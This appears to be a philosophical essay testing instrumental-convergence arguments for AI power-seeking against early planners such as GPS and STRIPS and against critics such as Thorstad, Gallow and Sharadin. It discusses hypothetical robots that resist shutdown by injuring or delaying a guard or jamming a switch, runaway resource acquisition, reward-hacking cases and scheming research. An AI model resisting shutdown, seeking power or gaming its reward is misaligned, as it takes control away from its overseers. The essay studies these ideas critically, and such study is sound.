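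Training, as well as planning, can find useful subgoals. If trainers ran a coffee-fetching robot thousands of times and strengthened whatever behavior led to coffee, the robot might learn a habit of keeping itself switched on. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. It is unclear how much planning this involved.

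These habits can persist after they stop being useful. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys where they were plentiful and ignored the chests. A good planner trying to open chests would not have done that, because the extra keys didn't help. Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a subgoal therefore isn't always evidence of planning. A habit is also weak evidence of what a system will do the first time somebody tries to switch it off, unless training included something similar. The argument applies to new situations only if the agent can trace the paths to its goal itself.

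Formal theorems about convergence don't use means-ends analysis either. In the best-known example, Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) use a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions and rewards, to prove that for most ways of assigning the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

These points weaken the inheritance argument. Premise 1 is well supported only for the idea of choosing actions by the differences they reduce, and none of the convergence arguments uses that idea. They assume that agents can work out what leads to what, which is the ability that setting subgoals depends on. Premise 3 is therefore false of the idea that most clearly came from a person's transcript, and true at most of reasoning about what leads to what, which Aristotle had already described.

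### When the junction has a price

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can know something would help and still not pursue it. The graph can show this too. Suppose the robot can keep running only by injuring the guard. It values a night of chess at 10, going into storage at 0, and injuring someone at −50. So it traces the paths correctly but still lets the guard switch it off.

Carlsmith answers a similar objection, that people often seem not to seek power. He thinks their restraint depends partly on what they would have to do or give up to get it. Most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For a very capable AI, many kinds of power might be as easy to get as the cheque. This is a good reply when effort or risk is the deterrent. It doesn't help with the guard, because a more capable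 agent may mind injuring people just as much. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the point more generally. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that the drawbacks will be small for a superintelligence has already assumed something about its desires.

An agent might also never consider gaining power as a means to its goal. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because its objective is faulty, plans to send electricity only to town A. It might plan strategically for this yet never consider plans that involve gaining control over people. Carlsmith admits that training could produce such a system, so he treats convergence as an empirical claim. But he suspects this would be hard to achieve, because the system's model would have to be good enough to show that control over people would help, while its planning consistently ignored this.

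Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue very much of it. Thorstad adds a third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that many agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk need this stronger claim, and faulty goals alone don't establish it. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a faulty goal but be no danger to anyone. To be dangerous, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

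Thorstad doubts that capable systems will turn out that way. In one of Russell's scenarios, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Carlsmith had already allowed that capable systems would understand what people want, and argued that the difficulty lies in getting them to pursue it. What a model writes about an imaginary case is good evidence of understanding, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do halfway through a long task. Still, Thorstad's test counts against Russell's scenario as a picture of language models, because the scenario depends on an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally.

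Thorstad also objects to the counting in Turner's theorem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. In the office example, listing ten storage rooms as separate outcomes would be enough, because ten of the thirteen outcomes would then require the robot to go with the guard.

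The natural reply is that if a robot's goal is coffee, it makes no difference which storage room the robot ends up in. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. Likely behaviour then depends on which goals agents have, which can't be determined by counting possible states. A defender can accept this and turn to the goals that developers choose. Almost every useful task needs a running machine, so the share of goals that favour the junction may well be higher than three in four. But the argument then rests on facts about developers and training, including any training to accept shutdown.

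### Desires picked at random

Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis much as Thorstad does, into a claim about what would be valuable to have and a claim about what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. He then tests the second claim mathematically, representing the desires of an imagined superintelligence, Sia, with a number for each way the world could turn out. He picks the numbers at random, so no world is more likely than another to suit Sia, and how much Sia likes one world can't be predicted from how much it likes the others.

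It follows that for any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow nevertheless finds that in larger decisions Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. The last bias appears in a simple game where each day Sia can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With ten prizes, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so Sia usually waits. The office robot's choice has the same structure, with one option leading to a single outcome and the other leaving three possible.

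But an option that leaves more choices can also be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it will probably begin by playing. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears, and that they don't favour acquiring resources or technology.

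One reply is that comparing two actions at a time misses convergence, because a step can be common to most of the best plans even if no single plan is a favourite. In the prize game, Sia is as likely to prefer any one prize as any other, but is still very likely to wait because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Gallow accepts this and uses it to derive the bias towards more choices. The remaining dispute is over how often gaining resources or staying alive works like waiting for the next prize.

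A stronger reply concerns Sia's random desires. Under Gallow's assumptions, Sia could love one world and hate another that differs only by a crumb on the kitchen table, even if both have fresh coffee. But a goal in the planning sense is only a condition to be met, so a robot whose goal is coffee counts both worlds as successes. If an agent's goals are of this kind, we can learn far more about its behaviour from facts about what leads to coffee. The convergence arguments do share this idea of a goal with AI planning, though the idea is hardly special to that field.

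Replying online to critics of a draft, Gallow agreed that his way of assigning probabilities to desires was the right thing to challenge, and asked what they would use instead. It's a fair question, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, doesn't provide an alternative. The best one is probably to base the probabilities on how developers train particular systems. Gallow ends by asking for more empirical work on the desires that future systems are likely to have.

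*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these. It finds some truth in the claim that agents converge on power, but concludes that the claim may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we can't always tell which of two options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the graph, because such an agent would have a path to almost every outcome, so its particular goal would matter less.

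### How much is enough

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances of achieving it, which leaves open what to compare them with. They can't always be the chances if the agent does nothing, because doing nothing is sometimes the best move. A job applicant might be certain to get the post unless he annoys the committee with another email. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal *G* if

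P(*G* | φ) > P(*G* | ψ)

The claim that "acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal" is then incomplete until it specifies an alternative. If the alternative is acquiring no resources, the claim is very plausible. But it is alarming only if agents often face that choice, and people could prevent that, for instance by giving every AI a basic income. If the alternative is acquiring moderate resources, the claim would be alarming if true, but Sharadin thinks it is false for a great many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

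Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where the agent has counted 99% of them fits better than one where it has counted half. Sharadin argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either. That seems right, since building more computers leaves just as many grains uncounted. Judging actions by fit alone is very close to hill climbing, the method by which the parent with the dead car would set off for nursery school on foot. Difference reduction therefore supports the sceptics in this debate, because an agent that did nothing else would have little reason to gather resources first.

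In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom anticipated something like the stick-of-gum case. He describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, he suggests, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly, without end, that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the agent still has reason to continue if it has nothing better to do and using the resources sacrifices nothing it cares about. By the same reasoning, an agent with a million dollars might slightly improve its chances of getting the gum, perhaps by paying a shopkeeper to stay open.

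So Sharadin's "just as likely" is probably too strong, but the gain is so small that almost any drawback, such as delay, would outweigh it. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so any detour to gather resources makes the milk later. Melanie Mitchell makes the same point about the cup of coffee, and it holds for a machine as well as for a person. The paperclip agent, by contrast, has no deadline and no other interests, and it never treats the job as finished. GPS stopped once it judged its goal met, and a planner that did the same would stop after counting the paperclips.

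## Which human features the arguments keep and which they drop

Arguments for convergent subgoals do without several features of GPS, including stopping at the goal. Premise 4 of the inheritance argument is that these arguments depend on the human-specific part of AI's planning concepts. A feature supports premise 4 only if the arguments need it and it came from people rather than from the puzzle, the computer or the programmers' convenience. The table shows which of seven features the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith need.

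| Feature | Present in GPS | Present in STRIPS | Needed by convergent-subgoal arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal set from outside | Yes | Yes | No, the goal can come from anywhere |
| An explicit goal | Yes, a stored description of the target | Yes, a logical formula | Not as a stored description, but something must steer the system steadily towards certain outcomes |
| Difference reduction | Yes | Yes, the unfinished proof is the difference | No |
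| Difficulty ranking | Yes, and it could rule out a subgoal | Only as an estimate that affected what to work on next | No, and ruling out hard subgoals would weaken them |
| Limited depth | Yes | Only a limit on the effort spent on each proof | No, and a tight limit would weaken them |
| Stopping when done | Yes | Yes | No, and it counts against unlimited resource acquisition |
| A static world | Yes | Yes | No, self-preservation needs a world that others can change |

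Difference reduction is the only one of the seven features that clearly came from the engineering student, and none of the arguments depends on it. The experimenter set the goal, and the static world came from the blackboard. The limits on depth and difficulty seem to have come mostly from getting a program to run. The explicit goal is therefore the best candidate for a human feature that the arguments keep, because they do depend on something like it.

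### A robot that already has power

Russell's coffee robot shows how far the early programs were from self-preservation. Suppose the robot is in an office, switched on, and its goal is to have a cup of coffee. It has two operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | The robot has power and is in the office | The robot is in the office | The robot is in the kitchen |
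| Fill a cup | The robot has power and is in the kitchen | Nothing | The robot has coffee |

Neither GPS nor STRIPS was ever given this task, so this account is inferred from their rules. GPS would find that the robot lacks coffee and choose "fill a cup". It would then compare the present state with what that operator requires. The power matches but the location doesn't, so GPS would make changing the location a subgoal and choose "go to the kitchen". The power also matches what this operator requires, so the robot would go to the kitchen, fill the cup and stop.

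STRIPS would make the whole precondition, "the robot has power and is in the kitchen", its subgoal. The theorem prover can immediately derive from the starting facts that the robot has power, which leaves only "the robot is in the kitchen" unproved. STRIPS searches only for operators that would supply the unproved part, so it would not choose an operator such as "plug in the charger", even if the list included one.

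The tasks that Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS include a condition of this kind. Five of the seven operators require the robot to be on the floor, where it starts. The plans for pushing three boxes together and for going to another room have no step for keeping the robot on the floor. STRIPS has to restore the condition only in the light-switch task, after one of the robot's own actions removes it. The coffee robot would be in a similar position only if its plan included switching itself off, and then it couldn't carry out the next step.

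PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, comes a little closer to self-preservation. It checks kernels, the sets of conditions that must hold for the rest of a plan to work. Power would belong to every kernel except the last, since each remaining action requires it. Suppose the plan requires the battery to be at least a tenth full, and the charge falls below that on the way to the kitchen. No kernel is true any longer, so PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan, and STRIPS makes charging the battery a subgoal (if the robot has a charging operator that works on a low battery). This is a modest form of self-preservation, but it starts only after the condition has failed. The robot can still respond to a low battery at that point, but it can't respond to being switched off because PLANEX is no longer running.

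### What the coffee robot would need

Before the robot can protect its power in advance, its planner must represent outside events, which classical planning leaves out. Suppose a guard switches off every machine at five o'clock. A programmer could describe the shutdown in the STRIPS format, with "the robot has power" on the delete list, but it would have to happen whether or not the planner chose it.

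The robot also needs to predict that the event will happen partway through its plan. Fikes and Nilsson's system treated actions as effectively instantaneous, so it couldn't represent that an errand begun at two minutes to five won't be finished by five.

Finally, the planner has to protect the conditions its plan needs. It must record that filling the cup depends on power, and treat the guard's round as a threat. Partial-order planners similarly used causal links to protect facts from their own later actions.

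With these additions, "keep the power on until the cup is full" becomes a subgoal. But the robot won't necessarily resist the guard. The planner can't change the guard's schedule, but it can schedule the errand for half past four. If the coffee machine doesn't come on until five, the planner needs another operator, such as asking the guard to wait or jamming the switch. Its choice depends on which operators the programmers listed and how it compares them. STRIPS chose what to work on next using a formula that included the cost of the operators used so far, so a high enough cost for jamming the switch would have made the search favor asking.

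People anticipate what others will do, but so does a chess program, which has to allow for its opponent's moves. The additions also have no counterpart in the static problem on the engineering student's blackboard. GPS and STRIPS therefore don't support premise 4 on self-preservation. That part of the argument needs a richer model of the world than either program had, and the think-aloud experiments didn't supply one.

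### How much coffee is enough

The rules of the two programs also suggest that a resource would become a subgoal only if an operator requires it and the solver lacks it. For example, if coffee costs one coin and the robot has none, getting one coin would become a subgoal, but getting a hundred would not, because one is enough to meet the precondition.

Suppose the kitchen is locked, and the robot could get in by asking for the key or buying the building, which would cost several million dollars. If the programmers have ranked a lack of money as a harder difference than a locked door, GPS will reject the subgoal of getting the money as too hard.

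This rule is a weak safeguard because it depends on the programmers' ranking, and a careless ranking could treat money as easier than doors. GPS could also return to a rejected goal when it had nothing better to try, so the rule only postpones extreme measures. STRIPS had no such rule, so if nobody answered the request for the key, the program might well start on the purchase.

Both programs would stop once the cup was full. GPS would find no difference left to reduce. STRIPS would prove the goal from its list of facts, and because a proof either succeeds or fails, it would have no 99% chance of success to raise to 99.9%. Fikes and Nilsson also acknowledged that PLANEX assumed the robot's sensor readings were correct. STRIPS therefore had no way to represent the slight uncertainty that keeps Bostrom's paperclip maker checking its work.

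GPS and STRIPS show that planning towards a goal isn't enough to produce unlimited acquisition. Success also has to be a matter of degree, and the agent has to give up almost nothing to get extra resources. The two programs aren't counterexamples to Bostrom's argument, because he specifies that the paperclip maker maximizes expected utility. He also argues that an agent could come to give up very little to get more resources. If a superintelligence could build spacecraft that copy themselves, a single launch might be enough to colonize much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers that worked out better uses for it.

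He allows that agents without such cheap technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find the investment worthwhile. These exceptions work roughly like GPS's difficulty ranking, since in both cases an agent ignores something useful because getting it is too much trouble.

Bostrom deliberately leaves a human motive out of his argument about resources. People often gather far more than they need, and he thinks much of this is for status, mates, friends and influence. A machine with no social rivals would still have other uses for resources, so Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that it would stop at some modest level. His argument also omits a human reason for stopping, the willingness to settle for a good enough result, which Newell had put into his chess program after considering how people try to play.

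### The goal on the blackboard

The best case for premise 4 concerns the goal itself. Omohundro's chess robot, Bostrom's sand counter and Russell's coffee robot each have a single fixed goal that governs everything they do. While the tape was running, the engineering student also had one, which the experimenter had written on the board. He presumably had other wishes, such as to eat or to avoid looking foolish, but in the experiment these had little chance to affect which rule he asked for.

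Newell and Simon wanted to know how a person reaches a goal, so they had good reason to hold the goal fixed. GPS reproduced the situation they had arranged, in which the goal comes from outside, has no competitors and is never in question, and STRIPS did the same. If the picture of an agent in the convergence arguments comes from this tradition, those arguments may rest on an assumption about goals that held for the student only because an experimenter had arranged it.

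This is a weaker claim than premise 4, because a single stable goal isn't specific to human thinking. It doesn't describe people well outside the laboratory either. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. For example, someone may decide to have a child expecting to value the child for its own sake later, though they don't yet. People also have several goals at once, as the bank robbery that Thorstad wouldn't commit illustrates. So if the single goal is a remnant of the experiments, it came from how Newell and Simon studied people rather than from how people generally behave.

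The student was also pursuing the target line at someone else's request, a feature of his situation that the convergence arguments drop. If the experimenter had ended the session early, the student would hardly have resisted in order to finish the problem, because being told to stop would have changed what he had reason to do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) builds this kind of deference into a robot. It models a person who can switch off a robot and a robot that can disable its off switch. A robot that is certain of its objective tends to have a reason to disable the switch, as in Russell's argument. The paper proposes making the robot uncertain about what the person wants, so that it treats a press of the switch as evidence that its action would be a mistake.

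Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee, and a 40% chance that the owner's doctor has forbidden it. Delivering the coffee is worth 10 in the first case and −20 in the second, and being switched off is worth 0. The owner knows which case is true and presses the switch only in the second. The robot's options are then worth:

- Disable the switch and deliver the coffee: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
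- Switch itself off: 0
- Leave the switch working and let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. It still plans and has subgoals, but it no longer treats its present estimate of the goal as final. It would have less reason to defer to an owner who often pressed the switch by mistake. The example shows that Russell's version of the argument depends on how sure the robot is of its goal. The student in the experiment had no reason to doubt his goal, and GPS couldn't represent such a doubt.

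### McDermott's warning

In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later wrote the planner Unpop, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). McDermott thought that a researcher who uses such a name is "merely begging the question" until shown otherwise, and should instead call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone can be convinced that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. In the same essay, quoted on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he complained that the name of GPS had "caused everybody a lot of needless excitement and distraction".

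GPS's use of the word "goal" survives this test fairly well. If its stored target is renamed G0034, the program still compares each expression with that target, uses any mismatch to choose a rule, and stops when none is left. If someone stores a different expression there, the program works towards that one instead. G0034 therefore does what planning requires of a goal, without any need to assume that GPS wanted anything.

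The sentence "a superintelligence will protect its goals" is harder to translate. Once "goals" becomes "G0034", a reader will ask what part of the machine the term refers to, whether there is only one of them, and what would keep it the same from day to day. These questions are easy to miss when the word is "goals", because people already know, more or less, what it is for a person to have a goal.

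One of Mitchell's examples is a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the goal of its Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players rather than just imitate them. Mitchell grants that such phrases can be shorthand, but thinks they can mislead the public and shape how even experts think about their systems. Because AlphaGo chooses moves that help it win, the phrase is a reasonable guide to how it plays, but not to anything outside the game.

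Mitchell also doubts that a superintelligence could have a goal as detached from everything else as the arguments require. She sees human intelligence as closely integrated with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure rationality" can be separated from them. On this view, the arguments leave out too much of the human mind to describe anything that could exist.

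But the evidence for that integration comes from people, so applying it to machines relies on the same inference from humans to AI that is criticized in the inheritance argument. The Sokoban network learned to plan, apparently without needing emotions or a sense of self. It is a very narrow system, though, and Mitchell's objection may apply more strongly to a machine that has to understand what people mean by an instruction.

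### Whether current systems have goals of their own

Goals are easier to attribute to animals than to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goals in most situations. Researchers have no comparable list for language models, and they dispute whether the models have drives at all. Several combinations of beliefs and goals might also predict a system's behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which combination it has.

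Some researchers think that colleagues have been too quick to attribute goals to AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. They argue that many of the findings don't justify the researchers' talk of beliefs, preferences and goals. One study asked models whether transcripts of interactions came from evaluations, and they answered more accurately than chance. The study called this ability "evaluation awareness". McDermott would presumably have preferred a neutral name such as G0035. In February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise called the evidence for deliberate scheming limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret without proper controls. But it treated goal-directedness as testable, by studying both a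 system's behaviour and its internal representations.

Another way to look for goals is to let a model choose its own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) had people and several language models do this in a controlled setting. The models behaved differently from one another, and none captured the full range of human exploration. If models had learned the human way of choosing goals from human text, they should have behaved more like people and more like each other. This is only one task, but the result is evidence against expecting a language model to have human goals because its training data came from humans.

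These doubts mostly concern goals that a system has of its own, but in practice the user often supplies the goal. Someone who tells an AI agent to repair a program states the goal as explicitly as the experimenter who wrote the target line on the board. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning covers this case. He notes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system can plan towards a goal once given a task and have no ongoing objectives the rest of the time. He also doesn't assume that a planner's objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances.

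Some of the convergence arguments need only a goal that lasts as long as a task. An agent that has to finish a repair by evening has a reason to keep running until then, but much less reason to preserve the goal once the repair is done or to gather resources for the following century. Bostrom's stronger conclusions need goals that last longer or can never be completely achieved, and a user's instruction doesn't automatically create such goals.

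Training can also give a system goals, including ones that nobody intended, because behaviour can earn a reward without serving its purpose. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and earned its reward by minimizing the number that looked dry. It put a bucket over its head, so it couldn't see any dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top. It learned to stand the red block on its end and let it fall.

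McDermott's warning applies to these examples too. Researchers describe some such failures as an agent learning the wrong goal. One agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful went on cutting as fast as it could elsewhere, until it had cleared the forest. It may have had the goal of cutting down trees, or just a habit of cutting whatever tree was in front of it. An agent with the goal might learn to guard its axe or its off switch, which an agent with only the habit would have no reason to do.

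The strongest reply to the doubts about goals is that selection for success may favour systems that have goals. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build planners with a broad understanding of the world. Many valuable tasks seem to need planning or benefit from it, developing planners may be the most efficient way to get good performance, and planning may emerge as a by-product of sophistication. Carlsmith's reasons against expecting this are that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, specialized systems may need less of it, and the risks might lead developers to avoid it. But by 2026 *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* was describing AI systems as increasingly working autonomously on long tasks. Planning is most useful for that kind of work, so the case for expecting planners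 has probably become stronger.

None of those reasons is based on how people think. Anyone who defends premise 4 by pointing to the single stable goal therefore has to show both that selection and training don't give an adequate reason to assume one and that the arguments fail without it. The arguments for goal preservation and unlimited acquisition do seem to fail without it, but the argument for staying on during a task needs only a goal that lasts as long as the task.

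Anyone who applies the convergence arguments to an actual system has to find something in it that functions as a goal, steering it towards the same outcome in situations unlike its training. For the stronger conclusions, that goal must also persist when the instructions change and outweigh whatever else the system has learned, including any training to accept being switched off.

A tester could change the time of the guard's round in the coffee robot example. If the robot delays the guard before it has the coffee but cooperates afterwards, that is evidence of a goal that lasts only as long as the errand. If it still delays the guard once it has the coffee, it may have a further goal that nobody gave it, or only a habit that no longer helps with the errand. To tell these apart, the tester could have the guard approach in a way that is new to the robot, so that the habit wouldn't work and only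 a new plan would keep the robot running.
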